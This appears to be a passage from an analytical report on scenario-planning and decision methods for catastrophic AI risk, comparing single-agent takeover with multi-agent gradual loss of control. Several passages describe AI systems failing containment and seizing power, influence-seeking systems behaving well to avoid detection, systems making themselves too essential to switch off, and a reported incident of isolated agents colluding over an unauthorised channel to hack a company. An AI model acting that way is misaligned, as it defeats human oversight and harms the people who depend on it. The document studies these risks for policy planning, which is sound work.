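This works only if at least one set of probabilities satisfies all the experts' answers. Roponen and Salo report that experts often struggle to give multipliers that obey the laws of probability. In their example of electricity production on an invented island, the estimates look reasonable, but the joint probabilities for nuclear power and renewable energy add up to 1.014. Their own method allows such answers and calculates the probabilities that fit them most closely. It also shows which multiplier is furthest from the fitted result, so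 that experts can reconsider it.

Even a complete and consistent set of pairwise answers doesn't determine the probability of every scenario. With 11 dimensions of three conditions each, there are 495 multipliers but 177,147 scenarios, and many sets of probabilities fit the same multipliers. Roponen and Salo's program tends to choose one that spreads probability fairly evenly. They consider this appropriate when experts have said nothing about further links, but it is still an assumption. Planners worried about one scenario can instead use the program to find the highest probability it could have, given the experts' answers.

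### Cross-impact balances

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle's method of *cross-impact balances*, published in 2006, does not use probabilities. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* explains that analysts score how strongly each condition promotes or inhibits every other condition, then look for futures that are stable. The method originated at ZIRIUS, a research centre in Stuttgart. Its web page, *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, recommends this kind of analysis for subjects that people understand only qualitatively but that are too complex to work through in their heads.

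Suppose planners have three dimensions with two conditions each: fast or slow progress, one dominant AI system or many, and strong or weak government rules. They fill in this matrix (the scores here are invented).

| If this holds | Fast (+) or slow (−) | One (+) or many (−) | Strong rules (+) or weak rules (−) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | | +1 | +1 |
| Slow | | −1 | −2 |
| One | −1 | | −2 |
| Many | +2 | | +1 |
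| Strong rules | −1 | −2 | |
| Weak rules | 0 | 0 | |

The +2 means competition among many developers strongly promotes fast progress. The −2 under "one or many" means strong rules help keep any one system from dominating, for example by stopping the leading company from buying its rivals. The full method gives each condition its own score, but with two conditions per dimension, one signed number is enough.

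To test a scenario, the planners take the rows for its three conditions and add up each column. The scenario is *self-consistent* if every total favours the condition that the scenario already contains. There are eight scenarios, and the planners can eliminate seven by hand:

1. If there is one dominant system, the total for progress is −1 or −2, which favours "slow". If there are many systems, it is +1 or +2, which favours "fast". This eliminates the four scenarios that combine "one" with "fast" or "many" with "slow".
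2. If progress is slow, the total for the number of systems is −1 or −3, which favours "many". This eliminates the two scenarios with slow progress and one system.
3. Fast progress and many systems remain, with strong or weak rules. With weak rules, the total for the number of systems is +1, which favours "one", so that scenario fails.
4. With strong rules, the totals are +1 for progress, −1 for the number of systems and +2 for rules. They favour "fast", "many" and "strong", so this scenario is self-consistent.

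In the surviving scenario, competition speeds up progress, rapid progress leads governments to adopt strong rules, and the rules preserve the competition. A cross-consistency assessment would not have revealed this loop, because it checks only whether two conditions can coexist. Fast progress, many systems and weak rules can coexist, but under these scores that combination would not last.

The result can depend on a single judgement. If strong rules had no effect on the number of systems, none of the eight scenarios would be self-consistent. The scores would then describe a world that keeps changing. Having many competitors would speed up progress, which would let one pull ahead. Competition would then fall, and progress would slow until others caught up.

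A self-consistent scenario is not necessarily likely, and the method does not estimate its probability. Roponen and Salo consider such methods easy to use and well suited to exploration, but note that planners cannot combine them with probabilistic risk analysis. An unstable future can also do permanent damage. In the example, "fast, one, weak rules" fails the test because a dominant system would eventually slow progress, but that system could seize power first. Planners should therefore not use the method to rule out short-lived but dangerous futures.

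### Fault trees

Planners worried about a particular disaster can work backwards from it. In a *fault tree*, the disaster is the top event, and each level below shows what would have to happen to cause the level above. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. Engineers use fault trees to assess the safety of nuclear power plants.

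Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, built a tree for a catastrophe caused by artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI significantly more intelligent than people in all respects. They concentrate on a *seed AI*, a system that can improve itself or design better successors until one of them is superintelligent and has enough of an advantage to dominate the world. The catastrophe requires six conditions, all joined by AND gates. Three concern the system's power:

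- Self-improvement can produce superintelligence.
- People build a seed AI.
- Containment fails, so the resulting system gains a decisive advantage.

The other three concern how it behaves:

- People's attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- It does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Each condition can have its own branches. A seed AI could be a new design, an emulation of a human brain, or something else, so an OR gate joins these options. Brain emulation needs an AND gate, because developers would have to scan a brain, convert the scan into a digital model and run the model.

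For independent events, the calculations are

AND: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Suppose each of the three steps towards brain emulation has a probability of 0.5, a new design has a probability of 0.3, and there are no other routes. The probability of emulation is then 0.5³ = 0.125, and the probability of a seed AI by either route is 1 − 0.875 × 0.7 ≈ 0.39. These numbers are invented, because Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities. They thought many of the probabilities were too uncertain to estimate without much more research.

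Barrett and Baum were also unsure about some of the gates. Developers might build four kinds of safety measure into a seed AI, including safe goals and goals that stay the same as it improves. If any one kind is enough, the defence fails only when all four fail, which requires an AND gate. If all four are needed, the defence fails when any one fails, which requires an OR gate. Barrett and Baum drew the gate as "AND/OR?" and suggested giving each possibility a probability. The choice of gate can matter more than the estimates. If each measure had an independent 30 percent chance of failing, the defence would have a 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.8 percent chance of failing with an AND gate and a 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76 percent chance with an OR gate.

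A tree shows planners where they could intervene. Preventing any one of the six conditions would prevent this kind of catastrophe. Barrett and Baum add possible interventions to the diagram, such as boards that review risky research, and draw arrows from each one to the events it would affect.

But a tree doesn't remove the problem of dependence. Barrett and Baum note that if developers build a seed AI early, it may improve more slowly and be easier to contain, but people will have had less time to work out how to make its goals safe. The date therefore affects two branches at once. Other shared causes could make both branches fail together. Suppose a careful developer has a 20 percent chance of failing at containment and a 20 percent chance of failing at goal safety, while a developer in a race has an 80 percent chance of each. If the two kinds of developer are equally likely, each failure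 has an overall probability of 50 percent. Multiplying these gives 25 percent for both failures, but the correct figure is

0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.8² = 34%

### Why a tree suits a takeover better than a feedback process

A takeover is a good subject for a fault tree because it has a definite end point and several things must go wrong first. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) classes a sudden loss of control as a risk that comes from a single agent and follows a linear path from cause to harm, and recommends traditional risk techniques for linear paths. A gradual loss of control involves many agents and a non-linear path, for which Chin suggests methods that analyse the whole system.

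Non-linear failures can happen even when no component breaks. Chin's example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered in less than half an hour. An official investigation found that one very large sell order, followed by selling by high-speed trading programs, had caused the fall. The danger came from the programs' reactions to one another. In a tree with "the market crashes" at the top, "a program sells shares" would be an ordinary event that happens thousands of times a day.

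Feedback is difficult to draw as a tree because an effect can also be one of its own causes. Suppose firms replace workers with AI, the workers have less to spend, and the firms respond to falling sales by replacing more workers. "Firms replace workers" would have to appear both above and below "people spend less". Planners could draw a separate box for each event in each year, but three events over ten years would require 30 boxes, and most of the probabilities would depend on what happened the year before.

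The distinction is less clear than Chin's labels suggest. Self-improvement is a feedback process, since each system helps to build a better one. Barrett and Baum can represent it in a tree because they ask only whether it starts and whether anything stops it. Planners who wanted to know how fast it would proceed, or how rivals would react along the way, would need a different model.

Cross-impact balances can represent feedback loops, but they show only which combinations of conditions are stable, not how the world reaches them. The standard cross-impact simulation decides each event once, so it can't follow a loop over time either. Gordon describes Julius Kane's KSIM, a 1972 variant that replaces events with quantities and adjusts them at each time step. It suits feedback better, but its users need to judge how strongly each quantity affects the others.

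### The cost of asking about links

Gordon's method requires *n*² − *n* conditional judgements for *n* events, so the number grows quickly, from 90 for 10 events to 1,560 for 40. He warns that experts could well tire before they finish. He also notes that links among three or more events may matter, but that asking about them would add enormously to the work. Forty events can form 9,880 groups of three.

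Kilian and colleagues list 46 conditions, so even the symmetrical multipliers would require 981 answers, one for each pair of conditions from different dimensions. An expert who spent 30 seconds on each answer would need more than eight hours, compared with a few minutes for each of the survey's forms.

Planners can save time by asking only about links they consider important, but leaving out a link assumes that one condition doesn't directly affect the other. A fault tree needs fewer answers because it covers only the routes to one event. Its lower branches still require conditional judgements, such as how likely containment is to fail if a seed AI exists and superintelligence is possible.

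Researchers disagree about whether conditional questions are easier than ordinary ones. Roponen and Salo describe an argument that they may be. An expert who estimates the overall probability of a fast takeoff must average over every kind of world in which it might happen, while a conditional question leaves fewer worlds to consider. Gordon calls it unproved that conditional estimates are more accurate. Experts may also confuse a conditional probability with its reverse. A fast takeoff could make centralised control very likely even if most centralised projects never led to a fast takeoff, but an expert in a hurry might give the same number for both probabilities.

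Planners who only want to compare bundles A and B can avoid most of these questions. The probability of three conditions is

P(a, b, c) = P(a) × P(b | a) × P(c | a and b)

For bundle A, the planners would ask each expert how likely AGI is, how likely centralised diffusion is if there is AGI, and how likely a fast takeoff is if both hold. They would ask three similar questions about bundle B, and could also ask how harmful each bundle would be as a whole. With these eight answers from each expert, they could compare the bundles without assuming that the conditions are independent or averaging their separate impacts.

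## One highly capable agent or many interacting systems

Careful conditional questions won't help planners if experts interpret "one" and "many" differently. One expert may be counting companies, another AI systems, and a third separate goals. Others may be thinking mainly about how suddenly things go wrong. Planners need to ask about each of these separately because the answers may differ.

| Question | Answer that suggests "one" | Answer that suggests "many" |
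|---|---|---|
| How many developers lead? | One is years ahead | Several are close together |
| How many AI systems have real influence? | One | Thousands or millions |
| Do the systems share goals or coordinate? | They act together | Each pursues its own task |
| How does harm arrive? | In a sudden event | It builds up over years |

Millions of copies of one system might secretly share a goal and behave like a single agent. Two systems that control rival countries' weapons could start a war within minutes, while a single system might take ten years to gain control.

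Four questions with two possible answers each give 16 combinations, but only 12 are distinct because the question of coordination doesn't arise when only one system has influence. People who speak of "one or many" usually consider only two of these: one developer whose single system takes over suddenly, and many developers whose separate systems do gradual damage.

The choice of policy can depend on any of the four answers. Government inspection of the leading AI project is most useful when one developer is far ahead, even if that developer's customers run millions of agents. Rules for how automated agents interact are useful when the agents act separately, but may achieve little if they cooperate in secret.

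### What the main theories claim

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency could be a superintelligent AI system or a world government, and a singleton might run on one machine or millions. In Bostrom's best-known scenario, one system becomes so much more capable than everyone else that nobody can stop it.

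In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) identifies two ideas that arguments of this kind often rely on. The first, the *orthogonality thesis*, is that a system with any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. The second, the *instrumental convergence thesis*, is that systems with very different goals have the same reasons to protect themselves and acquire resources. In a thought experiment attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a system that has to prove a famous mathematical conjecture takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers, without any malice toward the people who also need those resources.

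Eric Drexler doubted that highly capable AI would have to be a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described a growing collection of AI services, each with a limited task. One service might design chips and another might write training software, so AI could speed up its own development without any single system trying to improve itself. His argument is a reason to expect many systems, but those systems could still do harm.

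In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, told two stories about how AI systems might go wrong. In the gradual story, AI makes people much better at achieving whatever they can measure. For example, police forces can measure reported crime more easily than actual crime, so automated policing eventually brings the figures down by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. At first, people notice such problems and choose better measures. As the systems become more complex, people need AI to check the AI, and the checking systems also pursue something measurable. Many people grow richer in the meantime, and there may be no "discrete point" at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

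In Christiano's sudden story, training produces some systems that seek influence. Developers find them hard to weed out because behaving well is also the best way for them to gain influence. The systems do useful work until society depends on them so heavily that it could not recover if many failed at once. Then a war or a cyberattack sets off a chain of failures, and people permanently lose control. This can happen when the gradual story is already well under way, so the two stories are not alternatives.

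Christiano expected AI to spread widely before either failure. He thought that with fast enough progress, much the same problems would arise inside a single laboratory. If so, the number of influential systems depends partly on the speed of takeoff.

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, treats speed and the number of systems as separate questions. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he imagines companies adopting software that can manage staff and negotiate deals. Companies that keep their human managers fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, until they can make almost anything without human help. For a while they supply people with plenty of cheap goods, but eventually they use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to survive. The outcome is the same in a second version, where the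 software replaces engineers before managers.

Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning one that continues no matter who carries out which step. If one member of a group walking to a restaurant wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Similarly, if a government shut down one automated company, its competitors would take over its business.

One objection is that a company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could trade just as efficiently, and the shareholders would not want to run out of oxygen. The real danger would then be unfaithful AI rather than competition. This objection is strongest for harm that the shareholders would suffer themselves. A company's owners may profit from using up water that other people need, as with ordinary pollution, and each company may expect a rival to take the water if it doesn't. Critch considers it valuable,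 and arguably necessary, both to build AI systems that strongly prefer human survival and to weaken competitive pressure.

The failures Critch describes among many interacting systems can also be fast. In one story, automated organisations begin trading in a new digital currency, and early in the second year they start covering the Earth with factories. In another, two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons and retaliate automatically, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone.

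Kasirzadeh focuses on how the harm would happen. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken institutions over time until a triggering event causes a collapse from which civilisation can't recover. Both can end abruptly, but the trigger in the accumulative case might be an event that a society with stronger institutions would have survived.

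Some definitions of existential catastrophe exclude accumulated harm. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines a catastrophe as a "single decisive event rather than any combination of events that is bad ...". An expert who followed that definition could not count a slow decline as an existential catastrophe, however bad the result.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over governments and companies without a triggering event or any one AI system seizing power. These institutions serve people partly because they need taxpayers, workers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over more of these roles, people lose that leverage.

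*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes three kinds of failure among interacting AI systems. In *miscoordination*, systems with compatible goals fail to cooperate. In *conflict*, the systems' goals clash. In *collusion*, systems cooperate when people don't want them to. Pricing programs that learned to keep prices high together would be colluding, even if no company had told them to. Better coordination among AI systems could therefore prevent miscoordination but cause collusion.

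| Account | Leading developers | Influential systems | Coordination | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's takeover | Usually one | One | Does not arise | Sudden |
| Christiano's gradual story | Several | Many | Not needed | Gradual |
| Christiano's sudden story | Several | Many | Systems fail together, perhaps without a plan | Sudden, after a long build-up |
| Critch's automated companies | Many | Many | Trade, but no common plan | Over years, or much faster |
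| Critch's accidental war | Two countries | Two | Conflict | Sudden |
| Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk | Any number | Many | Not needed | Gradual, then a collapse |
| Gradual disempowerment | Any number | Many | Not needed | Gradual |

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for METR by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), describes how a large number of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many agents from one developer acted together, so the incident fits neither the usual picture of a single dominant system nor that of many separate ones.

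### What scenario sets count

Published scenario sets usually specify whether one developer or several build advanced AI, and leave the other questions to the writers of each story. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, each with two endings. The Centre's *The future of AI* sorts them by whether automated research makes AI improve quickly or progress levels off, and by whether a single dominant actor or several competitors develop advanced AI.

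These two variables come from a longer list. The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 parameters that could change major decisions about AI, then kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations, and reduced these to about ten storylines.

Of the nine parameters, the closest to "one or many" is whether there is a *clear front-runner*, defined as a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors. Another is whether anyone knows how to make AI systems share their developer's goals. None covers how many systems have influence or whether they coordinate with one another.

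The team also considered a parameter for *decisive strategic advantage*, which it defined as AI able to undermine nuclear deterrence, but dropped it because superintelligence would probably bring such an advantage anyway. This kept the list short but left no separate parameter for a superintelligence that other systems and governments could still hold in check. A future with that kind of superintelligence could still be one of many interacting systems.

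In *Big AI*, one of the five scenarios, a few dominant companies deploy many capable agents throughout the economy. Concentrated development in this scenario therefore does not mean a single powerful agent.

The team's choice of combinations also affects comparisons. The team left out futures in which powerful open-weight models are available and large-scale misuse does not follow. It considered such futures plausible but thought misuse was more relevant to policymakers. The ending *A bright winter* does describe a benign decentralised world, but one where progress has stalled. Because of this omission, readers could easily conclude that widely available, powerful AI always leads to disaster.

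RAND's set has a similar structure. In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) cross the number of developers with four outcomes for world politics.

| | The United States gains power | Its adversaries gain power | Both lose power | Development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several developers race | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
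| One developer leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The researchers drafted their futures after reviewing the literature, then revised them using 26 interviews. They chose futures for their potential impact rather than their probability. Interviewees regularly named the degree of centralisation as an important influence on the outcome, and governments can affect it, for example through export controls on chips.

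In *The AGI Coup*, a few companies dominate development and deploy their systems too hastily. The systems coordinate, make themselves too essential to switch off, and become the world's most powerful coalition. The scenario is in the one-developer row, although it has several companies and many AI systems. In *The Wild Frontier*, states, companies and other groups run their own AI systems for their own purposes, and damage comes from accidents, misuse and rivalry. An important difference between the scenarios is whether the systems act together, and neither of RAND's axes covers that.

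Anyone comparing the two rows to see whether "one" is more dangerous than "many" would count the coup against "one", but it would fall under "many" if the rows counted AI systems instead of developers. The axes also omit pace. Pavel and colleagues point out that people might also voluntarily hand authority to AI because it made society more efficient. That could slowly lead to much the same loss of control as the coup.

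Planners can fix much of this without writing new scenarios. If they label each scenario with answers to the four questions, readers can see which pairs differ in only one respect and compare those pairs fairly.

### What researchers expected in 2021

A 2021 survey went to 135 researchers working on AI safety and governance, 75 of whom replied. Respondents had to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, then divide the probability among five scenarios and "other". The five were a takeover by a single superintelligent system, Christiano's gradual story, his sudden story, a war that AI had helped cause, and deliberate misuse.

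The median probabilities for the five scenarios were similar, between 10 and 12.5 percent, and the median for "other" was 20 percent. The averages were higher, at 15 to 18 percent for the five and 25 percent for "other", because a few people gave very high probabilities. Each of the five scenarios had at least one supporter who gave it 70 percent or more.

About 77 percent of respondents gave at least one scenario a probability of 5 percent or less, and 51 percent did so for at least two. The similar medians therefore reflected disagreement among respondents more than a shared belief that the scenarios were equally likely. Respondents were also not very sure of their opinions, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

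The condition that a catastrophe had occurred limits what planners can do with the figures. Suppose two researchers each attribute 30 percent of catastrophes to the gradual story, but an optimist puts the overall risk at 2 percent and a pessimist at 40 percent. The probability of a gradual catastrophe is then

0.3 × 2% = 0.6% for the optimist

0.3 × 40% = 12% for the pessimist

Their survey answers would be identical. In the ratings that Kilian and colleagues collected in 2022, the components of a single-agent future appeared more dangerous but less likely. Those ratings had no such condition, so the two surveys can't directly confirm or contradict each other.

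The organisers also defined "due to AI" broadly, counting any catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Taken literally, this includes a nuclear war in a world without advanced AI, if an AI system could have prevented it. The organisers said that they had intended to include such cases but that respondents might not have realised this. A planner deciding whether to slow AI down or speed it up would need to separate these cases from the rest.

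The scenarios also overlapped, as the organisers acknowledged. Suppose two researchers both believe that 40 percent of catastrophes would begin with a gradual loss of control and end in a sudden breakdown. One could assign the 40 percent to Christiano's gradual story and the other to his sudden story, so they would appear to disagree even though they hold the same view. The organisers could have prevented this with a rule, such as choosing the scenario that first made recovery impossible.

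About 69 percent of respondents said that, since entering the field, they had lowered their probability that a single superintelligence would be the cause. The organisers noted that this might only mean respondents now expected another disaster to happen first. The probabilities had to add up to 100 percent, so anyone who raised theirs for war or misuse had to lower it for another scenario.

### Why sudden events can score higher

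Gradual change can outrank sudden events on a likelihood-impact score, as trends did in the Canadian survey of disruptions. But respondents there were rating the trends themselves. If planners instead ask about the catastrophe a trend could lead to, sudden events have several advantages.

A sudden event has a date. Experts can estimate the probability that an AI system will seize control of a government by 2035, and they would probably agree afterwards on whether it had happened. In Christiano's gradual story, they might still be arguing in 2050 about whether humans had lost control. When the end point is this vague, some experts will give a low probability because they imagine a complete loss of human control, while others will give a high one because they think the process has started.

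The impact of gradual harm also depends on when planners measure it. In the invented example below, a takeover has a 5 percent probability, would happen within five years, and would cause 100 units of lasting harm. A gradual loss of control has a 30 percent probability, and its harm grows slowly.

| Years from now | Harm from a takeover | Expected harm from a takeover | Harm from gradual loss of control | Expected harm from gradual loss of control |
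|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 5 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 5 | 10 | 3 |
| 20 | 100 | 5 | 50 | 15 |
| 30 | 100 | 5 | 100 | 30 |

With the same beliefs, a team that looked five or ten years ahead would rank the takeover first, and a team that looked 20 years ahead would rank the gradual loss first. The survey ratings likewise gave opposite rankings under different rules for combining them. The study of 272 experts covered only five years, which may partly explain why its five most severe risks included no multi-agent risks.

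Planners can also miss gradual harm when they divide it into parts. Kasirzadeh's list of social risks from AI includes manipulation, disinformation, surveillance, discrimination and job losses. A risk register might score each of these as moderate but have no entry for their combined effects.

Suppose AI has a 40 percent chance of seriously weakening each of six institutions, such as the courts, the press and the banks, and the six chances are independent. Each weakened institution causes 2 units of harm. Adding up the separate entries gives an expected harm of 6 × 0.4 × 2 = 4.8. But suppose also that the country can cope with three weakened institutions and collapses if there are four or more. The probability of a collapse is

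15 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6² + 6 × 0.4⁵ × 0.6 + 0.4⁶ ≈ 0.18

There are 15 ways to choose which four institutions weaken and 6 ways to choose which five weaken. If a collapse causes 100 units of harm, its expected harm is about 18 units, nearly four times the total from the separate entries.

A shared cause widens the gap. Suppose there is an even chance that companies will race to deploy AI. Each institution has a 70 percent chance of weakening if they do and a 10 percent chance if they don't. Each institution's overall chance of weakening is still 40 percent, so its entry in the register would not change, but the probability of a collapse rises to about 37 percent.

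The accumulative hypothesis depends on a threshold beyond which damage to separate institutions turns into a collapse. If there isn't one, adding up the individual harms gives the right answer. Kasirzadeh argues that failures in connected systems can amplify one another, but leaves open where the critical thresholds lie. She suggests looking for them through risk assessment, past trends, expert judgement and continuous monitoring. Until there is evidence for a threshold, planners should treat the hypothesis as a reason to ask about combinations of harms, not as an estimate of how likely a collapse is.

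### Scoring harm that builds up

The easiest remedy is to score harm at several dates. If experts filled in the table above, their scores would show the takeover causing more harm at early dates and the gradual loss causing more at later ones, which no single date could show. Planners would still have to decide how much weight to give each date. The later scores would also be much less reliable, because almost any worrying trend looks catastrophic if extended far enough. For example, harm that grew from 2 units to 10 in five years might level off at 15.

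A second remedy is to score whole trajectories. The Centre for Future Generations wrote its scenarios year by year, with projections for each. In *Plateau*, the computing power used for the largest AI training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year, and in the take-off scenario it grows 3.5-fold. These projections track what goes into AI and how well AI can do research. Planners interested in gradual harm would need a similar curve for a measure such as the share of important government decisions that people can still overturn. They could describe a stable path, a slow decline and a fast decline, then ask experts to divide 100 percent probability among the three.

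That method does not require anyone to name the day on which people lose control, but it does need a good measure. In Christiano's gradual story, measures improve while the things they stand for get worse. Ministers might keep the formal right to overturn every decision while relying entirely on AI systems to tell them which decisions needed attention. A curve based on that formal right would stay flat as their control declined.

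Planners can also ask whether people could still reverse course at each date. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined a world that has delegated its work to 100 billion AI workers. People who wanted to reverse that delegation would have nobody else to do the work, and the AI workers would be powerful enough to stop them. In Critch's story of automated companies, people eventually agree that something has gone wrong, but by then the companies' facilities are well defended and supply people's basic needs.

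A point of no return can come long before the worst harm. Suppose that in the example above, by year ten, people depend on AI too heavily to turn back. The harm by then is only 10 units, but 100 units have become unavoidable. Counting all 100 raises the expected harm at year ten from 3 to 30, well above the takeover's 5.

Asking the same question can reveal a serious danger behind a series of small losses. In *Decentralised mayhem*, an ending from the Centre for Future Generations, a research collective gets past the safeguards on a powerful open-weight model, and uncensored versions spread online. Criminals then use them in a wave of attacks on shops, transport networks and local governments. Victims can recover from most of the attacks, but nobody can recall the copies already online.

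Irreversibility alone is a poor measure of danger. Few countries could give up electricity or would want to. Planners should ask both how hard a change would be to undo and how bad things would become if nobody undid it. They should also specify who would have to act and what they would lose by acting. A country might be able to withdraw AI from its economy but refuse because it would fall behind economically and militarily, as Christiano expects of states that slow down on their own.

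Scoring reversibility changes the example more than the other remedies do, but it also requires the hardest judgement, because experts can disagree by decades about when a society loses the ability to turn back. Estimating harm at several dates requires less agreement, so a team could start there and assess reversibility only for futures whose harm grows quickly.

### When a takeover should still come first

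Better scoring might show that gradual harm is the larger problem, but a government could still be right to deal with the risk of a takeover first. A takeover may leave no second chance, whereas a slow decline may give people years to notice and correct mistakes. Critch similarly argues that a slow war gives people more opportunities to make peace.

What matters for the order is how much a government loses by waiting. Continuing the example, suppose that work on takeovers would reduce their probability from 5 to 3 percent, which would prevent 2 units of expected harm, but only if it started now. Work on gradual loss of control would reduce its probability from 30 to 25 percent. That would prevent 5 units if it started now and 4.5 if it started in five years. A government that can do only one at a time would prevent

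2 + 4.5 = 6.5 units by starting with takeovers

5 + 0 = 5 units by starting with gradual loss of control

It should start with takeovers even though they are the smaller problem. The order reverses if delay would reduce the 4.5 units to below 3, for example because companies and government offices had by then become too dependent on AI to change course.

The argument for dealing with takeovers first therefore assumes that people will recognise gradual harm in time. Christiano gives two reasons to doubt this. In his gradual story, AI systems increasingly shape the information that people would need to see the problem. In his sudden story, if people deal well with small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that persuades them to take the larger danger seriously.

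A government might not have to choose if the same work reduced both dangers. Christiano thinks the basic problems are essentially the same whether AI spreads across the world or stays in one laboratory, so methods for making systems do what people intend would help in either future. Critch agrees that such methods are valuable but doubts that they are enough. If he is right, a government that learned to control a single powerful system would still need to deal with the competition that pushes companies to remove people from their decisions.

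## Comparing policies across futures

A government can choose between AI policies without first deciding which future is more likely or worse. It lists the policies in the rows of a table and the futures in the columns, estimates how each policy would turn out in each future, and compares the rows. The losses in this example are invented, and lower numbers are better.

| Policy | Loss in a single-agent future | Loss in a many-systems future |
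|---|---|---|
| Limits on the largest AI projects | 20 | 60 |
| Rules for interacting systems | 80 | 20 |
| A mixture of both | 40 | 35 |

The mixture combines weaker limits with simpler rules because the government cannot afford both programmes in full. It may be the best choice for a government that doesn't know which future it will face, even though it isn't the best policy in either one.

Let *p* be the probability of the single-agent future. The expected losses are

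limits: 20p + 60(1 − p) = 60 − 40p

rules: 80p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 60p

mixture: 40p + 35(1 − p) = 35 + 5p

The mixture has a lower expected loss than the rules when *p* is above 15/55 ≈ 0.27, and a lower one than the limits when *p* is below 25/45 ≈ 0.56. A rough range such as 0.3 to 0.5 is therefore enough to choose the mixture. If experts' estimates ran from 0.3 to 0.7, the table would not settle the choice, but it would show how much a wrong choice could add to the expected loss. At 0.7, the expected loss is 38.5 for the mixture and 32 for the limits, so choosing the mixture would add 6.5 units.

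These calculations assume that a policy doesn't affect which future arrives. Limits on the largest projects would probably make a dominant system less likely. If the limits cut *p* from 0.5 to 0.3, their expected loss would rise from 40 to 48, because the future without a dominant system, where they work badly, would become more likely. Planners can allow for this by estimating a separate *p* for each policy.

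### Regret

Planners who don't trust any value of *p* can compare policies by *regret*, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best policy for that future:

regret = the policy's loss − the lowest loss of any policy in that future

The lowest loss is 20 in both futures, so the regrets are as follows.

| Policy | Regret in a single-agent future | Regret in a many-systems future | Largest regret |
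|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Rules | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Mixture | 20 | 15 | 20 |

The *minimax regret* rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the mixture. A more cautious-sounding rule, choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss, gives the same result. The mixture's worst loss is 40, compared with 60 and 80 for the other two policies.

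The two decision rules can select different policies when some future is terrible whatever the government does. Suppose that in a third future, limits lose 95, rules 94 and the mixture 96. The worst-case rule would now select rules because of a one-unit difference in a future that the government can hardly affect. The largest regrets would stay the same, because the regrets in the third future are only 1, 0 and 2.

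Planners can also set a maximum acceptable loss and look for a *robust policy*, one that performs acceptably across many futures. Ram (2012) similarly describes evaluating options under deep uncertainty as a search for those that consistently reach desirable levels of performance. If the government will accept a loss of up to 45, only the mixture qualifies. At 60 the limits qualify too, and at 30 no policy does. Because the chosen level determines which policies qualify, planners should set it before they see the results.

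### Scoring several objectives at once

A single loss figure combines deaths, money, freedom and everything else the government cares about. Goodwin and Wright (2001), in *Enhancing Strategy Evaluation in Scenario Planning*, warned that planners who compare strategies informally across scenarios may choose an inferior one. They thought existing formal procedures would probably be impractical in most settings and proposed decision analysis instead, partly because it documents the reason for the choice.

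*Combining scenario planning and multi-criteria decision analysis in practice* (Montibeller, Gummer and Tumidei, 2006) describes this framework as scenario planning combined with multi-attribute value theory. Its simplest form uses the weighted totals that Wright and colleagues recommend. In the invented table below, the first number in each pair is the safety score and the second is the economic growth score. Higher scores are better.

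| Policy | Scores in a single-agent future | Scores in a many-systems future | Totals if safety has a weight of 0.7 | Totals if safety has a weight of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | 90, 30 | 30, 30 | 72 and 30 | 54 and 30 |
| Rules | 20, 70 | 80, 60 | 35 and 74 | 50 and 68 |
| Mixture | 65, 50 | 60, 50 | 60.5 and 57 | 56 and 54 |

With a weight of 0.7 on safety, the mixture has the smallest maximum regret, 17, compared with 37 for the rules and 44 for the limits. With a weight of 0.4, the rules have the smallest, 6, compared with 14 for the mixture. Two ministers could therefore agree on every score and still disagree about the policy. They could see from the calculation that they disagree about how much growth to give up for safety, a question that more research on AI wouldn't settle.

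Goodwin and Wright liked scenario planning partly because it avoids subjective probabilities, which are prone to serious biases. But the scores and weights are subjective too. Planners have to use the same scale in every future. If they gave the best policy in each future 100 and the worst 0, the best policy would score 100 even in a future where it led to disaster, the same as in one where it prevented all harm.

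Four or five scenarios may be too few for comparing policies across futures. *Extending the use of scenario planning and MCDA* argues for a larger, more varied set that planners can develop quickly, and for measures that compare options within each scenario and across all of them.

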